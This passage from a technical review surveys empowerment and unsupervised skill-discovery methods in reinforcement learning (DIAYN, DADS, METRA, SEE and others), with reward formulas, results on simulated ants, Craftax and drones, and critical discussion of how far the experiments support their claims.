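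### Predicting where a skill leads

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, turned the calculation around. Their method, DADS, has no network that guesses the code. It trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the code, and the reward is

r = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ],

where the average runs over other codes drawn at random. If a movement is eight times as likely under the current skill as under a random one, the reward is again 2.08 nats. A skill earns it by changing the state in a way that is predictable and unlike what the other skills would do.

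The codes are continuous, so nearby codes can produce similar movements. Half cheetahs, ants and humanoids all learned gaits. The prediction network also makes the skills easier to use, because a planner can predict the results of several skill sequences, choose the best and carry out its first part. The humanoid used this planning to follow a series of goals with no further training.

In the ant comparison, Sharma and colleagues had the network predict only the x–y position of the body. The ant could then earn a reward only by moving across the floor, not by adopting an unusual posture. This is a strong hint that the agent should learn to travel, though it doesn't specify how to move the legs. By contrast, the readings for Karl and colleagues' standing walker left out horizontal position. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later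 applied a more sample-efficient version of DADS to a physical four-legged robot.

### Goals as codes

Is an agent that learns to reach assigned goals also an empowerment agent? Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mathematics allows it. Let the code z be a goal state, and let the decoder be a Gaussian centered on the current state with a fixed standard deviation σ. The reward becomes

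r = −‖s − z‖² / 2σ² + constant,

which is the usual reward for approaching a goal. Nobody has to train this decoder. With σ = 1, moving from four units away to two raises the reward from −8 to −2, so the policy gets guidance long before it arrives. The price is a loose bound on mutual information and a set of goals that someone has to choose.

Choi and colleagues also tried methods between the two extremes. In one, the decoder learned only its spread. For a ball in a windy world, the learned spread was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one, so the agent was penalized less for missing in the direction it could not control well.

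Their tests on simulated bodies give some of the clearest figures on how many skills DIAYN can keep apart. After 10 million steps of training, the decoder identified the correct skill this often:

| Number of skills | Half cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 81% | 92% |
| 50 | 83% | 52% | 55% |
| 200 | 80% | 11% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.5% | 10% |

Asking for more skills did not produce proportionally more behaviors. With 1,000 skills, the decoder was only five times better than random guessing at identifying which skill the ant was using.

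When a skill ends in a state that the decoder associates with a different code, relabeling also uses the episode as practice for that other code. This made the humanoid's 1,000 skills much easier to recognize, raising accuracy from 10% to 76%, but it did not make them better at moving the body at a requested speed. When Choi and colleagues tested whether the agent could match the velocities of states taken from expert policies, the error rose from 0.33 without relabeling to 1.57 with it.

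### Covering more ground

Agents travelled farthest by stacking skills. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (Levy, Rammohan and colleagues, 2023) used goals as codes but let the agent learn the range of goals, which is a box around its current position. An entropy term pushes the box to grow, while a penalty for missed goals keeps it within what the policy can reach.

The lowest-level policy in their largest ant experiment had up to 20 actions to reach a nearby goal. The policy above it could set up to 10 such goals, and a third-level policy could set up to 10 goals for the second. One skill at the third level could therefore last up to 2,000 actions, although no policy had to learn a sequence of more than 20 decisions. A final policy, trained with a reward for reaching specified places, chose up to 10 of these skills.

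The specified places covered an area of 800×800 units, and the longest trips took more than 13 minutes of simulated walking. By comparison, *Hierarchical Empowerment* reports that the ant covered an area of 4×4 units in DIAYN's published results and part of a 30×30 area in those of DADS. The 800×800 area is about 40,000 and 700 times as large, respectively, but these ratios exaggerate the advantage of the learning objective because the older results come from different experiments without a hierarchy, and the 800×800 area comes from the final task, for which the agent received a reward.

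A fairer test used a 40×40 field for the ant and a 95-unit track for the half cheetah, with the same kind of final task for every method. DIAYN and DADS solved neither the ant task nor the half cheetah task. The DIAYN decoder's uncertainty about the code did not shrink during training, so its skills never specialized.

The agent learned to travel long distances from an objective that defined skills as places to go, but the researchers had supplied a lot of knowledge. They counted only the torso's position as a goal, gave the agent the simulator it needed to try out its skills, and used the box on the assumption that reachable places formed one large open region. In a maze, the box would stop growing at the first wall.

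### Why many skills barely move

An agent can get more reward from standing still than from running if the decoder can tell poses apart sooner than running directions. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the agent has eight skills. If the skills are poses that the decoder can tell apart after 2 steps, each yields 2.08 nats per step for the remaining 198 steps, or about 412 in total. If they are running directions that the decoder can tell apart only after 20 steps, each yields the same reward per step for 180 steps, or about 374 in total.

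In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021), a simulated walker trained without a task reward or an explicit diversity term learned static poses that resembled yoga exercises. In other settings, it unexpectedly learned behaviors such as walking on its head. The half cheetah, which has a simpler body, ran in both directions and jumped, so the method looked better there than on the walker.

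The problem is less serious in a gridworld because the agent can only occupy whole cells. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best DIAYN solution in a gridworld divides all the cells evenly among the skills, and that each skill spends equal time in each of its cells. When a body's pose varies continuously, skills can be perfectly distinct while all staying close to the starting pose. The bonus for random actions discourages this, but only if the random movements are large enough to make those poses hard to tell apart.

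Skill learners also tend to avoid unfamiliar states, because the decoder has not yet learned which code belongs there, so the reward is low. Gregor and colleagues saw this in their gridworlds, where the method described familiar areas well but failed to explore new ones.

A powerful decoder can make the learned skills worse. Choi and colleagues trained one on a ball moving in a plane with 20 skills. It identified the skill correctly more than 90% of the time, but it drew jagged boundaries between the skills, left over from nearly random early movements. Such boundaries give a policy little incentive to make large, orderly movements. They smoothed the decoder by limiting how sharply its output could change between nearby states. On the ant with continuous codes, smoothing and relabeling together raised the bound from −18.5 to 4.3 nats.

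### Rewarding distance

Another approach is to reward skills for how far apart they are. An earlier method from 2022 limited how quickly the learned representation could change with the state, so that only large movements could earn a large reward. METRA (metric-aware abstraction), which Park, Rybkin and Levine published in 2024, measures distance in time. Its network φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and the reward for one step is

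r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where z is a direction of length one. Training limits the change in φ between consecutive states to at most one. Added up over an episode, the reward is the total change in φ along the direction z, and that change can't be larger than the number of steps needed to get from the first state to the last.

A pose that takes 5 steps to reach can therefore earn at most 5, even if the agent holds it for the rest of the episode, while a run to a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200. These incentives are the reverse of those in the decoder example, and nobody has to specify that x–y position matters. But the reward still doesn't depend on usefulness, so a slow, pointless contortion that takes 200 steps to complete would count as much as the run.

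Ji and colleagues write that this form of reward produces sustained behavior that spreads through the available space, and that such methods work on complex bodies and from camera images. In their own experiments, replacing the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) with a more flexible network made training less stable and the behavior worse in every environment. The simpler form seems to help because it keeps the decoder from rewarding every small difference it detects.

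Park and colleagues concluded that mutual information is the wrong objective in continuous worlds. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, attribute the problem to the loose bound on mutual information instead. The usual decoder is trained to recognize the current skills, but training also uses it to evaluate changes to them. Suppose eight skills all wander around the starting point and the decoder gives each a probability of 12.5%. Sending them in eight different directions would raise the mutual information to nearly 2.08 nats, but the estimate from the old decoder could still be about zero, so training would not favor the change.

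They address this by giving the decoder the policy's parameters as an input, so that it can estimate how recognizable a proposed set of skills would be. In a two-dimensional room where each skill lasted seven actions, the agent learned 8.0 nats of skills, or almost 3,000 distinct ones. The method of Gregor and colleagues reached 4.1 nats, as did the new method without the extra input. DIAYN scored −0.4, which means its bound is very loose, since true mutual information can't be negative. In a room seen through 32×32-pixel images, the new method reached 5.7 nats, and none of the older ones exceeded 0.3.

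This is good evidence that a loose bound can hide a large set of skills. It doesn't refute the criticism from Park and colleagues, because only position varied in most of these worlds, so different skills had to lead to different places. Even with a tighter bound, an agent with many joints could still earn its reward with tiny movements. Nobody has yet shown that the method makes a simulated ant walk. It also needs a model of the world and a separately trained decoder for every policy parameter, of which there may be thousands.

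The two camps may be closer than they appear. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) introduces contrastive successor features, a method that keeps METRA's difference between states but returns to mutual information. Its decoder learns to pick the correct code out of a group of random ones. Levy and colleagues describe it as a mutual-information version of METRA with state-of-the-art results, although it scored only −0.4 nats in their two-dimensional room. That score is weak evidence about how far the method's skills can move a body, because the test measured how precisely seven actions could reach many different spots, and the method's reward deliberately departs from pure mutual information.

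*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses either DIAYN or METRA to help a legged robot explore while it learns a demanding movement. A task reward still determines which movement it should learn.

### Are skill learners empowerment agents?

Many researchers say that skill-learning methods are empowerment methods. The definition of empowerment doesn't require the channel's input to be a torque. If the input is a skill code, a policy that learns more distinguishable skills raises the mutual information toward the channel's capacity. Eysenbach and colleagues describe DIAYN as maximizing the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, a 2026 conference paper, still calls empowerment a widely used objective for skill learning.

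Gregor and colleagues argue that learning skills is a necessary part of becoming empowered, because a possible action is useless to an agent that can't learn to carry it out. Their method also estimates how many options the agent has in each state.

But the same paper treats seeking empowerment as a separate use of that estimate. An agent seeking empowerment would try to reach the state with the most options, ideally the one where it expects to have the most after further learning. In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) likewise separate finding the largest set of skills in a state from using the size of that set as a reward for reaching better states. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues write that "skill learning is not empowerment". A typical skill learner starts every episode in nearly the same state and has no policy for finding a better one.

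The two aims can lead to opposite behavior, as on the hill that is easier to descend than to climb, and the difference matters more when the agent cannot go back. On a ledge above eight inescapable pits, both kinds of agent would assign the ledge the same value, 2.08 nats. A skill learner can earn the full amount by jumping into a different pit for each code, while an agent that seeks empowerment would stay on the ledge.

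DIAYN showed a milder version of this. Its successful skills included falling over and diving, because the decoder can recognize a fallen body as easily as a running one. Skill learning therefore doesn't penalize falling, even though survival and balance were expected to be the most reliable consequences of seeking empowerment.

When Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway that led to a large room, its skills left the hallway because the decoder could tell them apart once they had spread out in the room. An agent that sought empowerment would also have entered the room, but it would then have stayed near the middle, where it had the most options.

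The objection about fixed starting points does not apply to *Hierarchical Empowerment*, where the agent practices skills from states it reached on earlier trips and so learns what it can do in many places. But none of its policies receives a reward for going where the agent can do more.

The label "empowerment agent" fits skill learners less well if it means an agent that moves toward states with more options, as agents did in the mazes and the block world. Skill learners maximize effective empowerment, the influence of the skills they have learned. Their gaits show what that objective can produce on a simulated body, but are weak evidence that an agent seeking potential empowerment would walk anywhere. To test whether it would, Ji and colleagues used the learned skills to score states and trained a second policy to seek the highest-scoring ones.

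## Agents that seek states with many skills

In Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), a method by Ji and colleagues, a skill policy measures how many distinguishable skills the agent can carry out from a state. This measure is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment. A separate behavior policy earns a reward for reaching states where the measure is high. The early pendulum agent also sought states with high empowerment, but its program could calculate each state's empowerment directly.

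### Two policies in one episode

Every training episode has two stages. The behavior policy controls the body for the first 100 steps. The agent then records the state it has reached, draws a random skill code and switches to the skill policy for the rest of the episode, which lasts 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in a survival game. Throughout the second stage, the skill policy receives the same code and recorded state as inputs.

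Because of this switch, the agent practices its skills wherever the behavior policy takes it, not only near a fixed starting point. When the behavior policy begins to favor a promising region, the agent also practices its skills there, so the estimates for that region improve.

Each code is a list of 2, 9 or 16 numbers, depending on the task, that together represent a direction. A classifier plays the role of the decoder. It compares an earlier state s with a later state s₊ and learns to pick the code in use out of a large batch. It scores a code z as

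f(s, s₊, z) = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s)) / τ,

where the network φ turns a state into a list of numbers and τ is 0.1. METRA and contrastive successor features use the same difference. But contrastive successor features compare consecutive states, while SEE compares states that are a random number of steps apart, about 100 on average for the robots and 20 for the game. A skill scores well only if the classifier can recognize it from where it leads over that time.

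### From exploring to measuring

The skill policy's reward for reaching a state s′ is

r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ ln [ average of exp f(s₀, s′, zᵢ) ],

where s₀ is the state in which the skill began. The average runs over 1,024 codes, namely the one in use and 1,023 random ones. With λ = 1, this is the usual decoder reward, and its average is a lower bound on the mutual information. With λ = 0, only the first term is left, and the policy earns more the farther it moves the representation in the direction of its code.

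Suppose the code has two numbers and a skill changes φ by one unit in exactly the right direction. The first term is 10 and the logarithm is about 7.94, so the full reward is 2.06 nats. If the skill goes twice as far, the first term doubles to 20, but the full reward rises only to 2.41 nats. Once the classifier recognizes the skill, the full reward therefore gives the agent little incentive to go farther. The first term alone gives it a strong incentive to explore, but doesn't measure information as the full reward does.

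Ji and colleagues want both, so they change λ during training. It stays at 0 for the first 30% of the steps, rises steadily to 1 over the next 50% and remains there for the final 20%. The estimates should therefore approximate a lower bound on empowerment only toward the end.

SEE scores a state with a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a policy will collect. The critic predicts the reward for each of eight random skills started from that state, and the behavior policy receives the average as its reward for being there. The agent does not have to carry out all eight skills.

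Ji and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this kind of training never lowers the mutual information from a given starting state. A perfectly trained classifier makes the lower bound exact. Improving the skill policy with the classifier fixed then raises the bound, and retraining the classifier can only raise it further. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and some shortcuts that make SEE practical add further errors. In the robot tasks, for example, SEE relabels recorded steps with the skill code that fits them best. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the estimates and makes some skills collapse into one another.

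In continuous worlds, SEE also needs protection against tiny movements that carry a lot of information. Ji and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the classifier's training states, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant and 0.01 for the blocks. The classifier then can't rely on movements much smaller than the noise, while the policies still receive exact readings. The game's states are discrete, and its classifier trains without noise.

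### Walking to the middle of an arena

In the first test, Ji and colleagues placed a four-legged ant and a ball in a walled arena. All 42 state variables counted as outcomes, including the ant's joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball. The ant started near a corner. They trained SEE with five random seeds for 500 million steps each and evaluated the policies in 128 new episodes.

The behavior policy walked the ant to the central region and kept it there, and the skills then spread out across the arena. So an agent that seeks potential empowerment can learn to walk, which neither the model-based walker nor the Latent-GCE hopper was reported to do. This is probably partly because the ant, unlike the walker and the hopper, could sense its horizontal position, and it could reach a wider range of positions from the middle than from a corner.

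In the second test, called AntSoccer, only the ball's two coordinates counted. The ball lay at the center of the arena, and the ant started four-fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball. The behavior policy took the ant to the ball, and the skills had it kick and dribble the ball in different directions. During training, the ball visited 539 of the arena's 576 one-meter squares. Starting close to the ball made the task easier, because the ant had to bump into the ball before it could learn that it could influence the ball.

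### A gripper and three blocks

The third test used a robot gripper and three cubes from BuilderBench. The cubes started in a corner of the play area and the gripper at a distant edge. Only the cubes' nine position coordinates counted. After 100 million training steps with each of five seeds, the behavior policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. This position makes sense because cubes in a corner can only move outward.

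Ghugare, Ji and colleagues (2025) designed the *BuilderBench* environment to test whether agents can learn to build structures. Knocking cubes about shows control over objects, but it is far from building. Stacking two cubes is one way to produce a recognizable arrangement, but many other skills do so with a single shove.

### The older methods on the same tasks

Ji and colleagues ran the same three tests on two baselines, Mohamed and Rezende's variational method and Latent-GCE, which they had already checked on a ball and a pendulum. They again used their own version of the variational method. The public Latent-GCE code lacked the part that learns encodings, so they added it and replaced the original image networks with ordinary ones that take numerical readings.

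| Test | SEE | Latent-GCE | Mohamed and Rezende's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, all variables count | goes to the central region | barely moves | barely moves |
| Ant, only the ball counts | goes to the ball | reaches the ball inconsistently | mostly stands still |
| Gripper and blocks | stays by the blocks | disturbs the blocks but ends up away from them | disturbs the blocks but ends up away from them |

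When the Latent-GCE agent did reach the ball, it kicked it into a corner, where the ball can travel in fewer directions. Latent-GCE had five seeds per test and the variational method had three, with as many training steps as SEE.

SEE clearly did better than both baselines, but the comparison does not isolate the reason. Both baselines measure open-loop empowerment. An ant that can't adjust its steps may have little more influence in the middle of an arena than near a wall, so even a perfect open-loop estimate might give it little reason to move. The baselines also trained their behavior policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that soon discards old experience, while SEE used an algorithm that reuses old experience. The tests did not include the model-based method of Karl and colleagues, which had done better on the pendulum than Mohamed and Rezende's method.

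### What the method depends on

The researchers also removed parts of SEE one at a time, with three seeds for each altered version. In one version, the behavior policy ran in 25% of the episodes and the skill policy in the other 75%, both from the usual starting state. The agent still learned meaningful skills, but its behavior policy ended up far from the arena's center, the ball and the blocks. One would expect this if the critic had to extrapolate how skills would work in places where the agent had never started one.

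Another comparison concerned the pairs of states used to train the classifier. Under the definition of empowerment, the first state in each pair should be the one where the skill began. SEE follows this rule in the game, but in the robot tasks it uses any two states from the same run, which gives the classifier more varied examples.

The stricter rule worked for the blocks and for the ant with the ball. But when all 42 variables counted, it overfit to small perturbations, and the ant hardly moved. In the game, the empowerment estimates collapsed under the looser rule, even though the agent kept unlocking many achievements. Ji and colleagues therefore use a different version for each kind of environment, which weakens the case that SEE is a single general method.

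They also replaced the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s) with a more flexible network. The ball visited 280 squares instead of 539, and the skills barely moved it. In the test where every variable counted, this version's empowerment estimate was higher than standard SEE's, but the ant behaved worse.

### Seven or eight achievements in a survival game

The most ambitious test used Craftax-Classic. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Craftax* as a much faster version of Crafter, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player must gather materials, craft tools, eat, drink, sleep and fight enemies in a new world each episode. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing itself and its surroundings, and it has 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond or defeating a zombie.

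Ji and colleagues gave SEE no reward for achievements and used them only to evaluate the agent. They counted the achievements unlocked by the behavior policy and the skill that followed it together. After a billion training steps, the agent consistently unlocked 7 or 8 per episode. They trained it with five seeds and tested each in 128 new worlds.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that achieved the best earlier result for an agent without task rewards, about 5.5. (This is Faisal Mohamed, not the Shakir Mohamed who worked with Rezende.) The agent seeks states from which the future is hard to predict, so its reward has little to do with control. It had outperformed three established exploration methods in the same game.

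| Training reward | Achievements out of 22 |
|---|---|
| SEE, with λ rising from 0 to 1 | 7 to 8 |
| SEE, with λ = 0 throughout | more than 9 |
| SEE, with λ = 1 throughout | far fewer |
| Hard-to-predict futures | about 5.5 |
| The game's own reward | about 90% of the maximum reward |

The last row comes from Matthews and colleagues, who trained an ordinary PPO agent on the game's reward for a billion steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a similar agent that trained for ten billion steps and unlocked almost every achievement in each episode, but collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. SEE's agent therefore covers the earlier part of the game, which involves wood, stone and simple tools.

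SEE does outperform the earlier method, but the two agents were not compared under equal conditions. To train its classifier in the game, SEE copies the simulator's state at the switch point and runs new skills from the copy. These runs add 0.9 simulator steps for every ordinary one but are left out of the reported count, so a billion reported steps involve about 1.9 billion simulated ones. A physical robot's state cannot be copied this way.

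SEE also had help from counting only the 12 entries in the agent's inventory as outcomes, while Mohamed and colleagues based their agent's exploration reward on the full observation. Of the 22 achievements, 16 add something to the inventory or use something up, including all the crafting and nearly all the collecting. An agent that tries to produce many different inventories is therefore likely to unlock some of these achievements.

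In the rows for λ, the version with λ = 0 unlocked the most achievements, although its values no longer estimate a lower bound on empowerment. The version with λ = 1 throughout kept the proper information reward and unlocked far fewer. At one billion steps, where SEE is compared with the earlier method, λ had reached only 0.4. Much of SEE's score may therefore come from the incentive to move the representation a long way, and less from the empowerment estimate than readers would assume from the headline number. The two effects are hard to separate because an agent has to discover what it can do before it can estimate its options.

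### Gathering, tools, houses and survival

Ji and colleagues present their results in the game as the first large-scale evidence for the old predictions that empowered agents gather resources, change their environment and survive. They illustrate these behaviors with selected episodes, using one seed per example, and add pictures of environment changes from the other four seeds. The pictures make it unlikely that the behaviors were a fluke of one training run, but they do not show how often an agent behaved this way.

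#### Gathering and tool use

The agent collects wood and saplings while the behavior policy is in control, and its estimated empowerment rises. In one episode, it collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword during the first 100 steps. Starting from that point, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy. Ji and colleagues describe the first stage as accruing power and the second as spending it.

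This is the best evidence so far that an empowerment agent will stockpile resources, previously the prediction with the least support. The skills are expected to change the inventory, since the inventory is what counts as an outcome. But the behavior policy gets no direct reward for owning wood. Wood increases its reward only if it lets the skills produce a wider range of later inventories, which is the theory's explanation for gathering. The same argument explains the crafting table, which the agent needs to make tools. It explains the sword less well, because a sword helps only in fights.

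#### The house

Early in training, the agent surrounds itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues call this a house and interpret it as a defense. The structure is more complex than one would expect from an agent never rewarded for building, and a shelter would protect its future options.

A simpler explanation is that the agent places things because each placement changes its inventory in a way that the classifier can detect. Every plant uses up a sapling, and every table uses up wood. An agent that places things only for this reason would also end up surrounded by them. Timing could help decide between the explanations. If the agent builds mostly at night and survives longer inside, the house is a defense.

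The agent built the house "early in training", possibly during the first 600 million steps, when λ is 0 and the skill policy learns from the exploratory reward alone. If so, the house is weak evidence about what an accurate empowerment estimate would lead an agent to do. Ji and colleagues also list house building among the skills, so it illustrates how the agent uses its influence better than which states it seeks.

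The block-world agents that bridged lava and dug caves still provide clearer evidence of agents modifying their environment, because Salge and colleagues ran about 50 lava trials and could trace each action to an increase in the places the agent could reach. But those agents had an exact simulator and a tiny world, while SEE learned its behavior in a large world that it could only partly observe.

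#### Survival

The agent learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues give the usual explanation, that a dead agent has no influence over anything. The result is more impressive because health, hunger and thirst do not count as outcomes and killing a zombie adds nothing to the inventory, so the agent's only reason to stay alive is what it could still collect or make.

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned survival skills but none of the more complex crafting, so crafting is not just a by-product of staying alive. This result doesn't show how well SEE's agent survives, which would require comparing survival times. Surviving a whole episode is not easy in this game. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the median episode lasted 632 steps, even though the agent had trained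 on the game's reward.

The agent also avoided a failure that Mantiuk and colleagues saw in their gridworld, where an agent rewarded only for empowerment survived by never leaving its starting state. SEE probably explores more because a random skill takes over in every training episode and the early reward favors skills that take the agent far.

### Choosing what counts as an outcome

The two ant tests use the same body and arena, but the ant heads for the middle in one and for the ball in the other. The intended difference between the tests is which variables the classifier receives, though the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the ant also starts much closer to the ball in the second test. The policies always receive the full state, so restricting the classifier's inputs changes only which effects the ant is rewarded for causing and doesn't hide anything it needs to walk.

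Ji and colleagues used the inventory as the outcome in the game because they did not want the agent to seek control over its exact health or hunger. If health were an outcome, a skill that lowers it by a chosen amount would be easy to recognize and would count as influence. The precaution is sensible, but it means that a person decided in advance which outcomes matter, including wood but not thirst.

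In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice when they measured the empowerment of people playing Crafter. They counted the object in front of the player, the inventory, and increases but not decreases in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement. By this measure, adults and children who unlocked more achievements also had more empowerment. Players' empowerment kept rising during play, while the variety of states they had visited leveled off. The study supports the idea that control over useful things goes with skillful play. But the researchers did not train an agent to seek empowerment, and their measure already favored the parts of the game that earn achievements.

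Choosing the variables gives an agent less guidance than writing a reward would. A reward for soccer has to specify where the ball should go, whereas SEE's ant learned on its own to approach the ball, which it could then send in many directions. Every real agent also has limited senses, so some selection is unavoidable. Still, the list of variables influences what an agent seeks, and experimenters can try several lists and keep the one that produces the most interesting behavior. Testing a game agent that counted all 1,345 readings would better show how much crafting results from empowerment without this help.

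### Measuring empowerment from recordings

SEE needs hundreds of millions of practice steps. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues instead estimate potential empowerment from recorded experience alone. The recordings show what some unknown policy did, so the method must infer where other behavior would have led.

It does this for 50 skills at once. For each skill, a network learns the probability of being in state s₊ at a random later time. This probability obeys a simple recursion:

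p(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) [s₊ = s] + γ E[ p(s₊ | s′) ].

The bracket equals 1 if the agent is already in s₊ and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The chance of finding the agent in s₊ combines the chance that it is there now with the chance that it gets there from s′. The recursion requires only s, a and s′, which one recorded step provides even if the policy that made the recording was unrelated to the skill.

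The method then adjusts the skills' actions to make their predicted futures more distinct. A penalty keeps those actions close to the recorded ones, since the networks have no data on untried actions. Small random changes to each action serve the same purpose as SEE's noise. Without these changes, 50 skills in a predictable world could reach the maximum of about 3.87 nats even if their paths barely differed.

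Garg and colleagues tested the method on recordings from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at two corridor junctions and low in dead ends. In another maze, it dropped at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. In a task with an ant and a ball, estimated empowerment rose as the ant approached the ball and peaked around it, fell sharply when the ant kicked the ball away, and recovered as the ant caught up.

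For a robot arm with a cube, the estimate rose as the gripper closed on the cube but fell while the arm held it in the air. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper must stay closed to hold the cube, which leaves fewer options than when the cube is on the table. An empowerment agent might therefore prefer to stay beside an object rather than pick it up, as SEE's gripper stayed behind the blocks.

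These maps look right, but the researchers could judge them only by eye because nobody can calculate the exact values for such bodies. They also adapted four other estimators to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, and another captured only the coarse pattern. The new method failed when the recordings near the ball contained mostly dribbling and the penalty was too strong. All the skills then copied the dribbling, and the map showed a hole where the peak should have been.

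The soccer map also makes SEE's first ant test harder to interpret. In the map, every variable counted, and the peak stayed with the ball even when the ball was in a corner. In SEE's arena, the ball was 1.5 meters past the center, so an ant drawn to the ball would also have ended up near the center. The test therefore can't distinguish a preference for open space from an attraction to the ball. Repeating it with the ball in a corner, or without a ball, would show which it was.

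### Using the estimate to explore

Garg and colleagues also used their estimates to help agents learn tasks with a reward. Each agent had to reach goals scattered around its environment and received no reward until it reached one. Simply rewarding the agent for high empowerment could keep it standing at a junction forever. They therefore trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along a path, including the part the agent had already travelled. The agent received a bonus for actions that led toward a junction and lost nothing by moving on. The bonus gradually decreased to zero by halfway through training.

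They tried nine combinations of task and recordings, with five seeds each. The bonus improved on the basic learning method in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. It helped in both cube combinations and with most of the ant-maze recordings. The researchers tried three bonus weights for each combination and reported the best, which inflates the results somewhat, although they tuned a competing exploration bonus in the same way.

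The bonus did not help in either soccer case, even though the empowerment map peaked in the right place. The ant started only about three units behind the ball, so reaching it was probably not the hard part. To succeed, the ant had to push the ball to one particular goal, and high empowerment near the ball does not indicate which of the many possible kicks to choose.

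## Physical robots and drones

Nobody appears to have trained a physical robot with a neural estimate of empowerment as its only reward, but related methods have been used on real machines. Three kinds of four-legged robot learned to walk from a skill-based reward, all with extra terms or rules that kept them from falling over or damaging themselves. A drone learned to fly inside a model closely related to the one Karl and colleagues used for empowerment, but the drone was trained with a task reward.

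### Plans for empowered drones

In their 2017 paper, Karl and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and named physical systems as future work. The abstract of the version they presented at a robotics conference in 2019 does not mention a physical machine.

From August to December 2020, researchers at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences in Germany worked on an information-maximizing controller for drones in changing environments, in a project called *Information Maximisation Drone Control*. The project's public description includes a plan to combine data from several sensors into a model of the surroundings, but it reports no flights or results.

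Empowerment has also guided a search for wireless transmitters, a task meant for search-and-rescue drones. A 2018 test used a simulation divided into cells, with no physical drones. The agent did not know how many transmitters there were and knew little about the obstacles, but it did almost as well as a Bayesian agent that had unrealistically good information.

So there seems to be no record of a flight by a drone trained on empowerment alone.

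### A drone that learned from half an hour of flight

Several of the same researchers did put a learned controller on a real quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. In *Learning to Fly via Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2020) trained the controller to fly the drone to a marker and hover there. They built the drone with 24 laser distance sensors, a motion sensor and a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer. It flew in a cage three meters square, and its frame could survive hitting the walls.

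The reward at each step was

r = −‖p − p_goal‖² − 0.1(θ − θ_goal)² − 0.1‖v‖² − 0.001‖u‖²,

where p is the drone's position in meters, θ its heading in radians, v its velocity and u the control commands. Hovering one meter from the marker costs 1 point per step, and hovering 10 centimeters away costs 0.01. This is plainly a task reward. The terms describe where the drone should be and how calmly it should fly, and none of them measures influence.

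A conventional controller first flew the drone toward random targets for about 10 minutes, because random commands would have left it on the floor or stuck against a wall most of the time, like the randomly controlled balls in the simulated box. The researchers trained a first model and policy on data from these flights, and that policy then collected the other 20 minutes of data. In total, the model learned from about 25,000 steps of real flight.

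The policy learned only from imagined flights inside the model. Each flight began at a recorded moment and lasted 3 to 10 steps, and a second network estimated the reward after the last step. When the researchers removed that network, or stopped the training signal from passing through the model, the drone never completed the task.

The learned policy set the drone's throttle and its desired tilt and turn. A standard flight controller adjusted the motors and leveled the drone whenever no command arrived, so the policy did not have to balance the drone by itself.

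Sensor quality made a large difference. The researchers held the drone's heading fixed and tested each set of sensors on nine combinations of start and goal. They counted a flight as successful if the drone stayed within 30 centimeters of the goal for three seconds.

| What the drone sensed | Success rate | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity from motion-capture cameras | 100% | 2.5 seconds |
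| Position from the cameras, no velocity | 100% | 7.6 seconds |
| Lasers and motion sensor, with a velocity estimate | 44% | 17.2 seconds |

When the drone also had to turn to a particular heading, it still succeeded every time with both camera measurements, but only two-thirds of the time without the velocity measurement. Even in the laser tests, the cameras supplied the compass heading and the marker's position, so Becker-Ehmck and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the drone can reach its goal with onboard sensors alone.

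This trial shows that a policy trained entirely in a learned model can control a physical drone, which removes one doubt about empowerment on real machines. The researchers kept the reward from shaping the model so that the model could still be used for other tasks. In principle, someone could use the same half hour of data to train a policy that seeks empowerment. Such a policy would probably stay away from the walls, as the simulated ball did, but no one has reported trying this.

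### A table-tennis arm that never left the simulator

*Empowered Skills* (Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) appeared at a robotics conference, but it tested its method only on a planar reaching task and in simulated table tennis. The method also combined the intrinsic reward with a task reward.

The aim was an arm that could return a ball in many ways, so that an opponent could not predict its shots. The researchers chose an outcome, such as where the ball bounced, and rewarded variety in that outcome alongside success at the task:

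objective = expected task reward + β × H(outcome).

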